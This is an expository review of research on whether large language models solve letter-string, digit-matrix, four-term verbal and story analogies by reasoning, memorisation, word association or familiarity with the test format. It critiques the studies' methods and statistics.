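Petersen and colleagues interpret Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string results as a sign of trouble with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (describing a problem in a new way that makes the analogy easier to see). Re-representation is the most plausible of the three, because GPT-4 did much better in the code experiment once it had turned the letters into numbers.

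*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a general idea of "next" inside Llama 3.1 70B. The model's accuracy fell as more letters of the alphabet were out of place. For each alphabet, the researchers extracted patterns of internal activity associated with "next". They expected these patterns to become gradually less similar as the alphabets became more disordered, but found no such gradient. This suggests that the model had no single representation of "next" that it used for all the alphabets, though the researchers caution that differences between the prompts could also explain the result.

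### Why a drop doesn't prove memorisation

GPT-3 can't have memorised the digit matrices, because they were new to it. Hodel and West were therefore too quick to take GPT-3's failures as a sign that its original success came from the training data, if that means it had memorised the test items. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came later and might have seen the matrices, but their scores on the original versions closely matched GPT-3's. Memorisation is therefore not needed to explain those scores, yet both later models still got an additional third of all the problems wrong when the blank was moved.

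Format familiarity is a more likely explanation. Models are trained to predict the next piece of text, which is the answer when the blank is in the last cell. If the blank is in the middle, the model has to read to the end of the grid and then fill in the earlier gap. The web contains many patterns to continue, and probably fewer with a gap in the middle. This would also explain why symbols made so little difference, since the answer still comes at the end.

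Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but all four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. Their accuracy apparently depended on how often a base appeared in their training data, even though they probably had not memorised individual sums in base 16.

One could test this explanation by rotating the grid. Suppose the blank is in the top left corner:

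| | | |
|---|---|---|
| ? | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |

Turning the grid through 180 degrees puts the blank last:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | ? |

The answer is 3 in both cases, and the rule is the same except that the digits now fall by two along each row. If GPT-4 solved the rotated grids but not the unrotated ones, the position of the gap would be causing its errors, not the relations between the digits.

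Psychologists who study children call such difficulties task demands, meaning anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as remembering a long instruction. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined these demands by giving the digit matrices to 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the more demanding condition, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of options, as Webb and colleagues had done with GPT-3.

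Models generally did better with answer options, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. Hu and Frank also tested one seven-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and its accuracy started to rise earlier with options than without them. A researcher who only asked for written answers might have concluded that the ability appeared later in training than it did.

In the original results, GPT-3's lead over the students was much larger with answer options than without, so the options helped GPT-3 more than they helped people. Subtracting the drop in people's scores can't correct for a task demand that mainly affects the model.

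Hu and Frank didn't test moved blanks or shuffled alphabets, and their main finding is about small models, so their work doesn't show that task demands caused GPT-4's failures. Almost any failure can be attributed to some extra demand, so this explanation needs its own test, such as the code experiment. And if a solver can use a relation only when the answer comes at the end of the text, that is a real limit on its reasoning, even if it has nothing to do with memory.

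A better test of item memorisation would compare performance on the published items with performance on fresh ones of the same type. This is easy with digit matrices because a program generates them. Webb and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their reply, using a second shuffled alphabet, and found no sign of memorisation.

Some of what the models learned carries over to altered problems. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on the original tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, and they describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. GPT-4's score of 47.7% on matrices with moved blanks also fits this, since a model is very unlikely to write out a correct answer by luck.

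### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that were out of date by 2026. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Published scores for such models on shuffled alphabets or moved blanks are hard to find.

The closest evidence comes from Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*. They gave two reasoning models text versions of Raven-style matrices, then a harder set with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated perceptual errors. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, although it wrote 3.4 times as much working, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The harder set changed several things at once, making the problems more complex as well as less familiar. Without human scores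 on both sets, it is impossible to tell how much of the models' drop exceeds the drop people would show.

Small models from 2026 still have trouble with some letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two of them, a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba, on three-letter strings. With two worked examples, both mostly solved problems such as a b c to a b d, where the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. They did worse when the first letter had to move back one place, as in b c d to a c d. Gemma produced the correct new first letter only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly. The alphabet appears in text forwards much more often than backwards, so familiarity with the relation may affect accuracy even when the alphabet is unaltered.

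The leading models of 2026 would probably do far better than GPT-4 on all the altered versions described here. They write out their working and often run code, and running code was enough to bring GPT-4 to human level on shuffled alphabets. But a high score would be harder to interpret than in 2023, because the problems from Hodel and West and from Lewis and Mitchell are now online too.

Strong models can still be inconsistent on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find simple, in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, where extra reasoning helped much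 less than it did with text.

Much of that gap could arise even if the model doesn't depend on wording. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). To detect dependence on wording, researchers have to check whether errors cluster in particular versions of a question, as they did when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank.

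## Four-term verbal analogies: memory, word association or relation

Verbal analogies are harder to make unfamiliar without turning them into different problems, because researchers can't easily give English words new meanings the way they can shuffle an alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell tested altered letter strings, matrices and stories, but not four-term analogies. Word association is also a more likely shortcut here than with letters and digits. "Poor" often appears near "rich", for example, so a model could choose it without using the first pair.

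### Scoring by log probability

As with the matrices, Webb and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as GPT-3's answer. For drive : car :: burn : ?, they compared the probabilities of "wood" and "fire" as the last word. They used log probabilities, averaged over the tokens when an answer had several, so that a long word didn't score lower merely because it had more tokens.

The intended answer is "wood", since people drive cars and burn wood, but GPT-3 could produce it in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "burn" alone GPT-3 gives "wood" a probability of 2% and "fire" 4%, and that putting "drive : car" in front raises "wood" to 6% and leaves "fire" at 4%. "Wood" is then the more probable answer because of the first pair. Now suppose that after "burn" alone it gives "wood" 5% and "fire" 4%, because people often write "burn wood" and hardly ever "burn fire".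 "Wood" would then be the more probable answer even if the first pair changed nothing. The researchers would mark GPT-3 right in both cases.

The score for an answer D is the sum of the two contributions:

log P(D | A, B, C) = log P(D | C) + [log P(D | A, B, C) − log P(D | C)]

The first term on the right is the association between C and D, and the bracketed term is what A and B add. Running the problem again without A and B would measure the association. Webb and colleagues report no such run, so their scores can't be used to tell how many of GPT-3's correct answers were due to this association. The bracketed term can also include some association, because a first pair about kitchens makes other kitchen words more likely, whatever the relation.

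People taking these tests saw both options at once, so a tempting wrong answer could distract them, whereas GPT-3 scored each option without the other in its prompt.

### GPT-3's results on the four sets

| Set | Problems | Relations | Chance | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | Categories, functions, opposites, synonyms | 50% | As good as or better than 57 adults |
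| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | The same four, plus linear order (month : year :: inch : foot) | 50% | As good as or better than 20 Yale undergraduates |
| SAT questions | 374 | Many kinds | 20% | Above the estimated average for students taking the SAT |
| Jones set | 120 | Categories, causes, composition | 50% | In the same range as 241 Wayne State undergraduates, but a little lower |

Webb and colleagues show the scores in charts but don't print the percentages. With two options, a solver who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will get about 75%, so scores on these sets overstate how many answers the solver knows. The UCLA test has only 20 problems for each relation, so a single item changes GPT-3's score on opposites by five percentage points.

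The Jones set is the newest of the four and the only one on which GPT-3 did worse than people, though only slightly. One would expect this if GPT-3 had memorised some of the older items, but the set's causal relations and tempting wrong answers could also explain the gap.

GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 3.24 times as high on near analogies in this set as on far ones (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 8.5). At that ratio, a score of 70% on the far problems would correspond to about 88% on the near ones. In a near analogy such as bowl : dish :: spoon : silverware, all the words concern the kitchen, so the topic alone favours "silverware". In a far analogy such as wrench : tool :: sad : mood, the topic of the first pair doesn't help with the second. Word association would therefore produce this gap, but reasoning as people do would also produce it.

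### What the code-trained model shows

Webb and colleagues also gave the UCLA test to three earlier versions of GPT-3. The base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, did fairly well. The version trained further on computer code scored close to chance, but the later versions, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to respond to prompts, scored higher again.

The base model's result shows that GPT-3 didn't need human feedback or example prompts to do well on verbal analogies. Whatever it used to solve them came from training to predict text. Webb and colleagues suggest that training on code reduced the model's ability to handle real-world concepts.

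The collapse could reflect lost memories, since later training can overwrite stored text, but training on code could equally have weakened word associations or the use of relations. It could also have changed how the model read the problems, because a double colon is an operator in several programming languages. The recovery doesn't settle which explanation is right, since Webb and colleagues say that OpenAI may have given the later versions more training on ordinary text, which could have restored any of these things. A better test of memory would compare all four versions on the UCLA items and on new items of the same kind. If the code-trained model had lost only memorised answers, its accuracy would have dropped only on the UCLA items.

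### Word vectors and the parallelogram rule

Programs could solve some verbal analogies by arithmetic long before GPT-3. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The parallelogram rule, which the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 as a model of human analogy, predicts that the answer to A : B :: C : ? will lie near this point:

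D ≈ C + B − A

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Let man be (2, 1), woman (2, 2), king (8, 1) and queen (8, 3.2). For man : woman :: king : ?, the rule gives:

(8, 1) + (2, 2) − (2, 1) = (8, 2)

The nearest word to this point is "king", at a distance of 1, while "queen" is 1.2 away. To avoid answering "king", programs usually exclude the three words in the question, which leaves "queen" as the nearest. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount Linzen's 2016 finding that programs often get the right answer only because of this exclusion.

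The rule also works for some relations much better than for others. Gladkova and colleagues found in 2016 that it did well on capitals and countries but worse on animals and their sounds, or parts and wholes. It has a more basic problem with opposites. "Poor" completes both love : hate :: rich : ? and hate : love :: rich : ?, so an exact rule would need these two equations to hold:

poor − rich = hate − love

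poor − rich = love − hate

Both can be true only if "love" and "hate" have the same vector, and "rich" and "poor" do too. Synonyms raise the same difficulty, though nearly identical vectors are less of a mistake for them. A program can still answer such items correctly in a multiple-choice test, because it only has to place the right answer closer than the wrong one.

The parallelogram rule is meant to use the relation in the first pair, but Rogers and colleagues found in 2017 that its success depended heavily on how similar the words were to one another. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, repeat their warning that such tests might not measure analogical reasoning. The warning also matters for the question of memory, because an embedding can get a published item right after training on text that contains no analogy tests. A right answer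 from GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence that it had memorised the item.

### When models write their own answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the rule describes the answers that people and newer models produce. They had six models complete 846 problems 40 times each, without options to choose from. An earlier study had already collected people's answers to the same problems. New participants then rated from 1 to 7 how well a sample of the answers preserved the relation.

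Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, but by at most 0.18 points. The models' advantage arose mainly because people gave many weak answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answer from each side, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse.

They also ranked about 2.2 million words by the parallelogram rule, by similarity to the third term (C), and by a conditional rule. The conditional rule used similarity to C if A was closer to B than to C, and similarity to B otherwise. Similarity to C predicted the models' answers slightly better than the other rules, placing 89% of them in the top 0.1% of words, compared with 86% for the parallelogram rule and 85% for the conditional rule. But a good answer is usually related to C anyway, as "queen" is to "king", so this is not clear evidence for association.

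The ratings separate the two explanations better. Models beat people by more on problems where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, and by slightly less where similarity to C was greater. So the models' better answers preserved the relation better and weren't just closer associates. But the researchers measured this fit in a separate embedding. Fit in the internal representations of four of the models predicted the ratings much less well. So although the parallelogram describes good answers, models may not use it to find them.

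Liu and colleagues think the models were probably not copying from their training data, because they often gave answers that no participant in the earlier study had given. For beggar : poverty :: child : ?, the models' most frequent answer was "innocence". Of 1,869 rated answers that came only from models, 217 got higher ratings than the best human answer to the same problem. These model-only answers are good evidence against copying from that study, but weaker evidence against copying from other text, since the models were trained on far more than those participants wrote. Models and people agreed most on relations such as opposites, where a model would usually give the same word whether it used memory, word association or the relation.

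### Taking away the first pair

A more direct way to measure association is to remove A and B and see how often the model still finds the answer. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2023) did this with Dutch analogies from Prowise Learn, an online learning platform for primary schools. Each problem had five options, all associated with C. Young children often answer such problems by association. Asked what belongs to a chicken as a stable belongs to a horse, a four-year-old may say "egg", while older children say "chicken coop".

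GPT-3 got 55% of 622 problems right, about the level of an 11-year-old. When given only the third term and the answer options, it got 33% right, compared with 20% for guessing. On the problems it couldn't solve that way, it scored 42%, about the level of a 10-year-old. Two simpler programs that used the parallelogram rule did worse than 7-year-olds on the full test.

The most revealing experiment tested the effect of changing only the wrong answers. The researchers first swapped the middle terms, so that key : keyboard :: page : book became key : page :: keyboard : book. This made the old wrong answers, such as "paper" and "cover", weaker distractors, because they were associated with "page", which was no longer the third term. GPT-3 solved 50% of the swapped problems, almost as high a share as of the originals. The researchers then took problems that GPT-3 and a second model had solved in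 both orders and gave them new wrong answers associated with the new third term, such as "typing" and "piano" for "keyboard". They also removed any problems that the models could solve from the third term alone. GPT-3 solved only 38% of the remaining 34.

It had answered all 34 problems correctly before the wrong answer choices changed, so its earlier success must have depended heavily on weak alternatives. With so few problems, though, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that their findings counted against the claim of emergent analogical reasoning in GPT-3.

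They give three reasons why GPT-3 might have done worse here than on the English sets: the problems were in Dutch, they had more options, and the wrong answers were designed to be tempting. The number of options explains a good part of the gap. A solver who knew 44% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 55% with five options, but 72% with two. GPT-3 also had to write its choice in this study, which can be harder for a model than a test that compares the probabilities it assigns to each option.

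### Newer models and the same test

Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) published a larger version of the study under the same title, with 855 problems and newer models, and reached a different conclusion.

| | Full problem | C and options only | Full problem, where C alone had failed | 12-year-olds on those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
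| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |

The three newer models could answer more than half of the problems without the first pair. The researchers also tested 120 Dutch-speaking adults, who got 57% right when they saw only C, the third term. Many of these problems are therefore poor tests of analogy for both people and models, since the right answer is the word most naturally associated with C.

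The fourth column is better evidence that the models used the relation. Claude failed 343 problems when it saw only C, but solved 80% of them, about 274, once it also saw the first pair. Guessing would have solved about 69. This method probably understates how much Claude uses relations, because Claude may also have used the first pair on problems it could have solved without that pair. Of the eight models in the study, only Claude showed no significant effect on accuracy from either tempting wrong answers or the distance between the two pairs.

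The adult result also casts doubt on an earlier suspicion of contamination. Stevenson and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could solve over 70% of the problems from C alone, and they suspected this was because they had already entered the same problems several times into GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is possible, and 70% is well above what adults managed. But any solver with a good knowledge of words should score high from C alone. If OpenAI had trained on the problems, GPT-4o should have kept the advantage, but it scored 58%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different sets of problems.

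Johnson and colleagues compared the wrong answers chosen by models, children and adults, and found that the models' errors were much more similar to one another's than to children's. The errors of GPT-4o and Gemini were somewhat like those of adults, though only four adults had answered each problem.

### Writing new word pairs

Removing the first pair from an analogy tests for word association but doesn't rule out memory. A model that had memorised the whole item would fail when given only the third term and succeed when given the full problem, just like a model that used the relation. Researchers need new problems to distinguish memory from use of the relation.

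One good design keeps C and the options the same and changes the first pair, so that the right answer changes too:

| Problem | Options | Answer | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive : car :: burn : ? | wood, ash | wood | The action is done to the object |
| dig : hole :: burn : ? | wood, ash | ash | The action produces the object |

A solver that ignores the first pair, or that has memorised "wood" as the partner of "burn" from the published item, will give the same answer both times and get exactly half of such problems right. Only a solver that uses the first pair can do better than 50% across many of these paired problems. The test writer would still have to check that the first pair doesn't favour the right option by topic alone, and that people agree on the answers.

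Published tests of current models on private four-term items are hard to find. The Dutch problems come closest, because children saw them in a commercial learning game rather than on ordinary web pages. GPT-3's modest score on them is consistent with familiar items having helped it in English, but the language, the extra answer options and the tempting wrong answers could explain the difference even if memory played no part.

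### The SAT questions

In the SAT questions, unlike the other sets, the solver sees one pair, such as mason : stone, and chooses the best match from five other pairs. For each option, Webb and colleagues added up or averaged the evidence from both of its words, C and D. This favours pairs of common words that often appear together, such as soldier : gun, whether or not they match the relation.

A solver can answer some of these questions correctly after seeing only part of each option. Stevenson and colleagues describe an experiment by Ushio and colleagues, who hid one word of each candidate pair from two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell by only 10 to 15 points and stayed at 30% or more, compared with 20% for guessing, so the wording of the options must reveal something about the answer.

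A program that counts phrases on the web can score about as well as an average student. In *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, Turney and Littman (2005) represented each pair of words as a vector of how often the two appeared together in various phrases, using page counts from the search engine AltaVista. If masons and stone appear in the same kinds of phrases as carpenters and wood, the two pairs get similar vectors. The program chose the option whose vector made the smallest angle with that of the first pair, and got 47% of the 374 questions right. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) describes a later version that also tried synonyms of the words in each pair. The ACL page lists its score as 56.1% and the average US college applicant's as 57.0%.

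That human figure is an estimate, and it isn't a high standard. A phrase-counting program almost matched the average student in 2006, and when a researcher combined the votes of online workers in 2013, their joint answers were right 81.5% of the time. GPT-3 did better than the average student, but that doesn't show how it compares with people who are good at these questions.

Many of the students had practised with the guidebooks and sample questions that publishers produced for years before the College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped analogies from the exam in 2005. The human average therefore includes people who had learned the format and its usual relations. A model trained on the same material would have a similar advantage, so its familiarity with the format is less unfair here than on the other sets. Memorised items are still a problem, because students practise on old questions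 and then sit an exam with new ones, whereas the research set takes some of its questions from the practice material itself.

Turney sends out the SAT questions only on request, which has helped keep them out of RelBERT, a public collection on the Hugging Face website that offers nine sets of analogy questions with the correct answers. But many of the SAT questions came from public preparation sites, so GPT-3's SAT score is the one most likely to include some remembered answers.

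## Choosing the analogous story

Word association should help less with stories than with four-term analogies. In the story sets by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, the right and wrong answers have the same characters and similar events, so a solver has to notice what causes what.

### How the stories differ

There are 18 source stories. Each has companion stories that keep or change its characters, its events, and the causes that connect the events.

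| Companion story | Gentner and colleagues' name | Characters | Events | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, correct | Literal similarity | Same | Same | Same |
| Near, incorrect | Mere appearance | Same | Same | Different |
| Far, correct | True analogy | Different | Same | Same |
| Far, incorrect | False analogy | Different | Same | Different |

In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues describe a fifth companion story in the UCLA inventory's file. It shares only its characters with the source story. The experiments below mostly use the two far stories.

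The two far companions to the hawk story differ mainly in the reason for the promise of peace. In the correct one, as in the hawk story, the promise comes from gratitude for an offer that followed a failed attack. In the incorrect one, Zerdia sells Gagrach the computer to get the promise, and Gagrach then uses it to defeat Zerdia.

### Scores for people, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Webb and colleagues gave each of 54 students nine near pairs and nine far pairs, and asked which companion story was the better analogy to the source. The students could also answer that both were equally analogous, but that answer never counted as correct. GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered the same question about every pair twice, once with each companion first, so each model gave 36 answers about near pairs and 36 about far pairs.

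The article shows GPT-3's scores only in a chart, but they can be worked out from its p-values. The p-value for the near pairs is 0.0039, which corresponds to 27 right answers out of 36. This is the probability of getting a score at least as far from 18 as 27 by tossing a coin for each answer. The p-value for the far pairs is 0.065, which corresponds to 24 right answers.

| | Near pairs | Far pairs |
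|---|---|---|
| Students | About 89% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3 | 27 of 36 (75%) | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| GPT-4 | Nearly all | 27 of 36 (75%) |

The students' far score comes from *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data. The students' near score is calculated from that figure and the odds ratio that Webb and colleagues report for GPT-3 against the students. Inani and colleagues give GPT-3's score as 0.67 in their text but 0.75 in their table. They used only far pairs, so 0.67 is correct. GPT-3 scored 0.75 on near pairs, which also happens to be GPT-4's score on far pairs.

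Webb and colleagues note that GPT-3 chose the correct story significantly more often than chance on near pairs but not on far ones. This difference is fragile, since one more correct answer on the far pairs would have lowered the p-value from 0.065 to 0.029. The evidence that students did better than GPT-3 is stronger, and 15 of the 54 students made no mistakes.

The pattern across tasks is some evidence that GPT-3 did not succeed mainly by memorising items. It beat the students on digit matrices and letter strings, which were new, and lost to them on stories that dated from 1993. One would expect the reverse if it had relied mainly on stored items. This argument is weaker if the stories were not in its training data, but then GPT-3 couldn't have memorised them anyway.

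GPT-3 sometimes explained its choices without being asked. On the far hawk pair, it correctly chose the story that ends in peace, but it described the shared pattern as offering something valuable "in exchange for a promise of peace". Karla gives the hunter feathers because he wants them, and he makes his promise afterwards out of gratitude. The bargain for peace is in the incorrect story. On the near pair, GPT-3 rejected the incorrect story because it had "a different ending". Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer, but these two would fit a model that matched the endings and gave little weight to the causes.

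### Which story comes first

Lewis and Mitchell had noticed an order effect in the UCLA data, so they repeated the test of far pairs with GPT-4 and with 240 people, who each judged six pairs.

| | Correct story first | Correct story second | Stories right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, UCLA study | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 | Between 9 and 11 |
| GPT-4, Lewis and Mitchell | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 13 |
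| People, Lewis and Mitchell | 292 of 373 (78%) | 272 of 347 (78%) | Not applicable |

Averaging over the two orders hides this problem. A solver that always chose the first story would average 50% without reading anything, but would get no story right in both orders. In the later test, GPT-4 averaged 86%, above the human participants' 78%, and got 13 of the 18 stories (72%) right in both orders.

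The evidence for the order effect comes from few answers. In the later test, GPT-4's answers for five stories changed from right to wrong when the correct companion moved to second place, and none changed the other way. If order made no difference, each of the five would have been equally likely to change in either direction, so the probability of all five changing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The probability is half that if one counts only the direction the UCLA data had already suggested. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in both studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both studies used the same 18 stories.

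If GPT-4 had memorised an answer such as "the one where Gagrach promises peace", that answer would have been correct in either order. So for at least five stories, GPT-4 either had not memorised the answer or failed to use it.

GPT-4 could instead have memorised the position of the correct answer. Story A is correct in all three example comparisons in the preprint by Webb and colleagues. Combs and colleagues also label the true analogy B and the false analogy C, so the published materials tend to put the correct story first. A general tendency to choose the first option is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't require GPT-4 to have trained on the stories. Testing GPT-4 on new stories could distinguish the two explanations, since a general tendency should be just as strong with those.

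The scores also don't show what GPT-4 answered when it was wrong. It may have chosen the first story, or it may have called the two equally analogous.

### Similar sentences

Lewis and Mitchell also found a shortcut in the stories themselves. In many sets, only the correct story follows the source almost sentence by sentence.

Their example is the set about Julius the mule and his pears. Each of the six sentences in the correct story, about Cindy and the records, has a counterpart in the same position in the source story. In the incorrect story, Cindy wants the records, finds that she can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. A solver could choose the correct story by noticing which one has more matching sentences, without working out why the characters acted as they did.

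To remove this clue, they rewrote the correct story in each set. The new version of Cindy's story has three sentences instead of six, but she still doubts the records, wants to buy them to find out, and can't afford them.

| | Original stories | Correct story rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31 of 36 (86%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 13.9 points |
| People | 564 of 720 (78%) | 503 of 720 (70%) | 8.5 points |

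GPT-4's drop was larger, but it amounts to only five answers. If all 36 answers in each condition were independent, the 95% margin of error on the drop would be about 18 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from a 32-point fall to a small rise. GPT-4's score fell 5.4 points more than people's scores did, with a margin of error of about 19 points on that difference.

The answers aren't independent, because each story appears in both orders. The five extra errors could come from as few as three stories. If GPT-4's two answers to each story always matched, each condition would effectively have only 18 results, and the margin of error on its drop would grow to about 26 points.

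Comparing the two versions story by story could give a more precise estimate, since GPT-4 answered both. If the rewriting turned five correct answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be about 0.06. If it turned seven correct answers wrong and two wrong answers right, the totals would be the same but the probability would be 0.18. Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4 was more sensitive to the rewriting than people were.

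The fall in people's scores is better established, with a margin of four or five points under the same assumption of independence. It suggests that similar sentences had helped people too, or that the rewritten stories were harder to follow. Very few participants are likely to have memorised these stories, so rewriting can lower scores even without memorisation. GPT-4's drop in score is therefore poor evidence that it had memorised the original wording.

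The rewriting may also have introduced a bias, because only the correct story changed. The incorrect story still mentions Cindy's disappointment, as the source mentions Julius's, while the rewritten correct story has only the word "sadly". A fairer test would rewrite both stories, or make the incorrect story match the source more closely, sentence by sentence, than the correct one does.

### A baseline that only measures similarity

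Inani and colleagues tested how often similarity alone identifies the correct story. They used the older model BERT to turn each story into a vector, then chose the far companion whose vector made the smaller angle with the source's. This method picked the correct story in 14 of the 18 sets (78%).

BERT was not asked which story was analogous, so this result can't come from a stored answer. The result means that the correct story is usually the more similar text overall, even though Gentner and colleagues gave both companion stories the same characters and similar events. Random guessing would get 14 or more of the 18 sets right only about 1.5% of the time. But with so few sets, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion correct runs from roughly 55% to 91%.

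GPT-3 scored 67% on the same pairs, and GPT-4 scored 75% in its first test. Neither did better than BERT's method, which doesn't involve finding an analogy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the GPT models, because they could answer "equally analogous" while BERT's method always chose one story. Still, a score of around 75% on these pairs is weak evidence that a model has understood the causes.

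The order of events may explain part of this. In one set that Inani and colleagues print, a principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise a teacher's, and she burns his office in revenge. In the correct story, a captain announces his own holiday but makes the crew stay on board, and a sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the incorrect story, the sailor first tries to blow up the cabin because he is impatient, and the captain then makes the crew stay to repair the ship. A solver could choose the correct story just by checking whether the captain makes the crew stay before the sailor attacks the cabin.

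The causes in a story are hard to change without changing the order of events, since causes come before their effects. But a writer could tell the correct story in flashback, or keep the order of the incorrect one and give the sailor a different motive. If a model still chose correctly, the order of events wouldn't explain its success.

BERT's vectors also reflect some of a text's meaning, so the 78% doesn't show exactly which features make the correct story more similar. In most sets, the two candidate stories were almost equally similar to the source. The size of the difference had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how many people got a story right.

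### Larger models and the hardest stories

Inani and colleagues then gave the far pairs to four newer models, asking each about every story 100 times. The models had to choose between two stories, and the correct one came first half the time. In a second condition, the model first wrote hints about the stories, and the researchers added those hints to the question.

| | Ordinary question | With the model's own hints |
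|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Students in the UCLA study | 84.7% | |

The larger models did about as well as the students on the ordinary question, and better with hints. However, the students lost marks whenever they answered "equally analogous", an option the models didn't have. Also, the 100 repetitions reduce the randomness in a model's answers but don't make the 18 stories more representative.

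Inani and colleagues accept that the models may have remembered the answers, which could partly explain why larger models did better. They argue that the gains from hints point to reasoning beyond memorisation, but the hints are weaker evidence than this suggests. The hint they print for the teacher's story tells the model to look for a motive, but it also explains why Story A matches and what is wrong with Story B, so it contains the answer.

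The template for requesting hints also lists the correct story first. If the researchers kept that order every time, it would have favoured a model with GPT-4's tendency to choose the first story. Writing hints could also help a model recall an explanation from its training data. Researchers could separate these two effects by having the model write hints about new stories listed in random order.

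The researchers also checked whether the models and the students found the same stories difficult. Across eight combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-4o mini with the ordinary question showed a statistically significant correlation with the students' scores (0.53, p = 0.025). This result may be due to chance, because if there were no real correlations and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant about a third of the time.

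A weak match in scores doesn't show that models and people solve the stories differently. On average, only about 27 students answered the far version of each story, so the human score for a single story is imprecise. Scores near 100% also leave little variation to compare. The four stories that students handled much better than the models are stronger evidence of a difference.

One of these is about Percy, a mockingbird who sings all through the warm season. When it gets colder, he sings for a squirrel, hoping for seeds, but she refuses because he sings so badly. In both possible matches, Sam spends all his money on travel and brings his mother a gift, hoping for a loan. In the correct match, his mother refuses because the gift is junk. In the incorrect one, she is already annoyed that he has been wasting his time while she worked. Inani and colleagues suggest that the models fail to track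 why she is disappointed.

Another possibility comes from the stories' resemblance to Aesop's fables. Percy's story resembles the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper because he spent the summer singing. The incorrect story about Sam is closer to that fable than the correct one is. The incorrect story is also closer to a fable in at least two other sets. The one about Cindy has the moral of the fox and the grapes, and the one about Zerdia resembles the fable of the eagle killed by an arrow with its own feathers on it.

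These fables are far more common in print than Gentner's stories. A model that recognised the fable and relied on its usual moral would choose the wrong answer, so this kind of memory would lower its score. The models' trouble with Percy fits this explanation, but one story isn't enough to establish it. Researchers could test it by replacing the animals in the source with people and checking whether the models improve.

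### When the wrong story looks more like the source

In the tests described so far, the two options had the same characters, so a preference for familiar characters couldn't affect the choice. Combs and colleagues asked 13 models to rank all five companions from most to least analogous, using the 16 sets that were complete in the inventory's file. GPT-4 always ranked the literally similar story first. In 12 of the 16 sets, it ranked the near incorrect story, which shares the source's characters but not its causes, above the true analogy.

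GPT-4 therefore seems to have given more weight to characters and setting than Gentner's theory would. It may still have recognised the causes, since it ranked the true analogy above the false one in all 16 sets. But order may have contributed to this result, because the true analogy came first in the prompt every time, and GPT-4 was also right on every pair presented in that order in Lewis and Mitchell's test.

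Combs and colleagues never shuffled the stories. They reasoned that the models were unlikely to learn the pattern because nobody told them which rankings were right. However, GPT-4 ranked all the sets in one continuous chat, so its earlier rankings were still visible and it could repeat them whether or not they were correct. All of GPT-4's rankings followed one of two patterns, which could reflect either consistent judgement or this kind of repetition.

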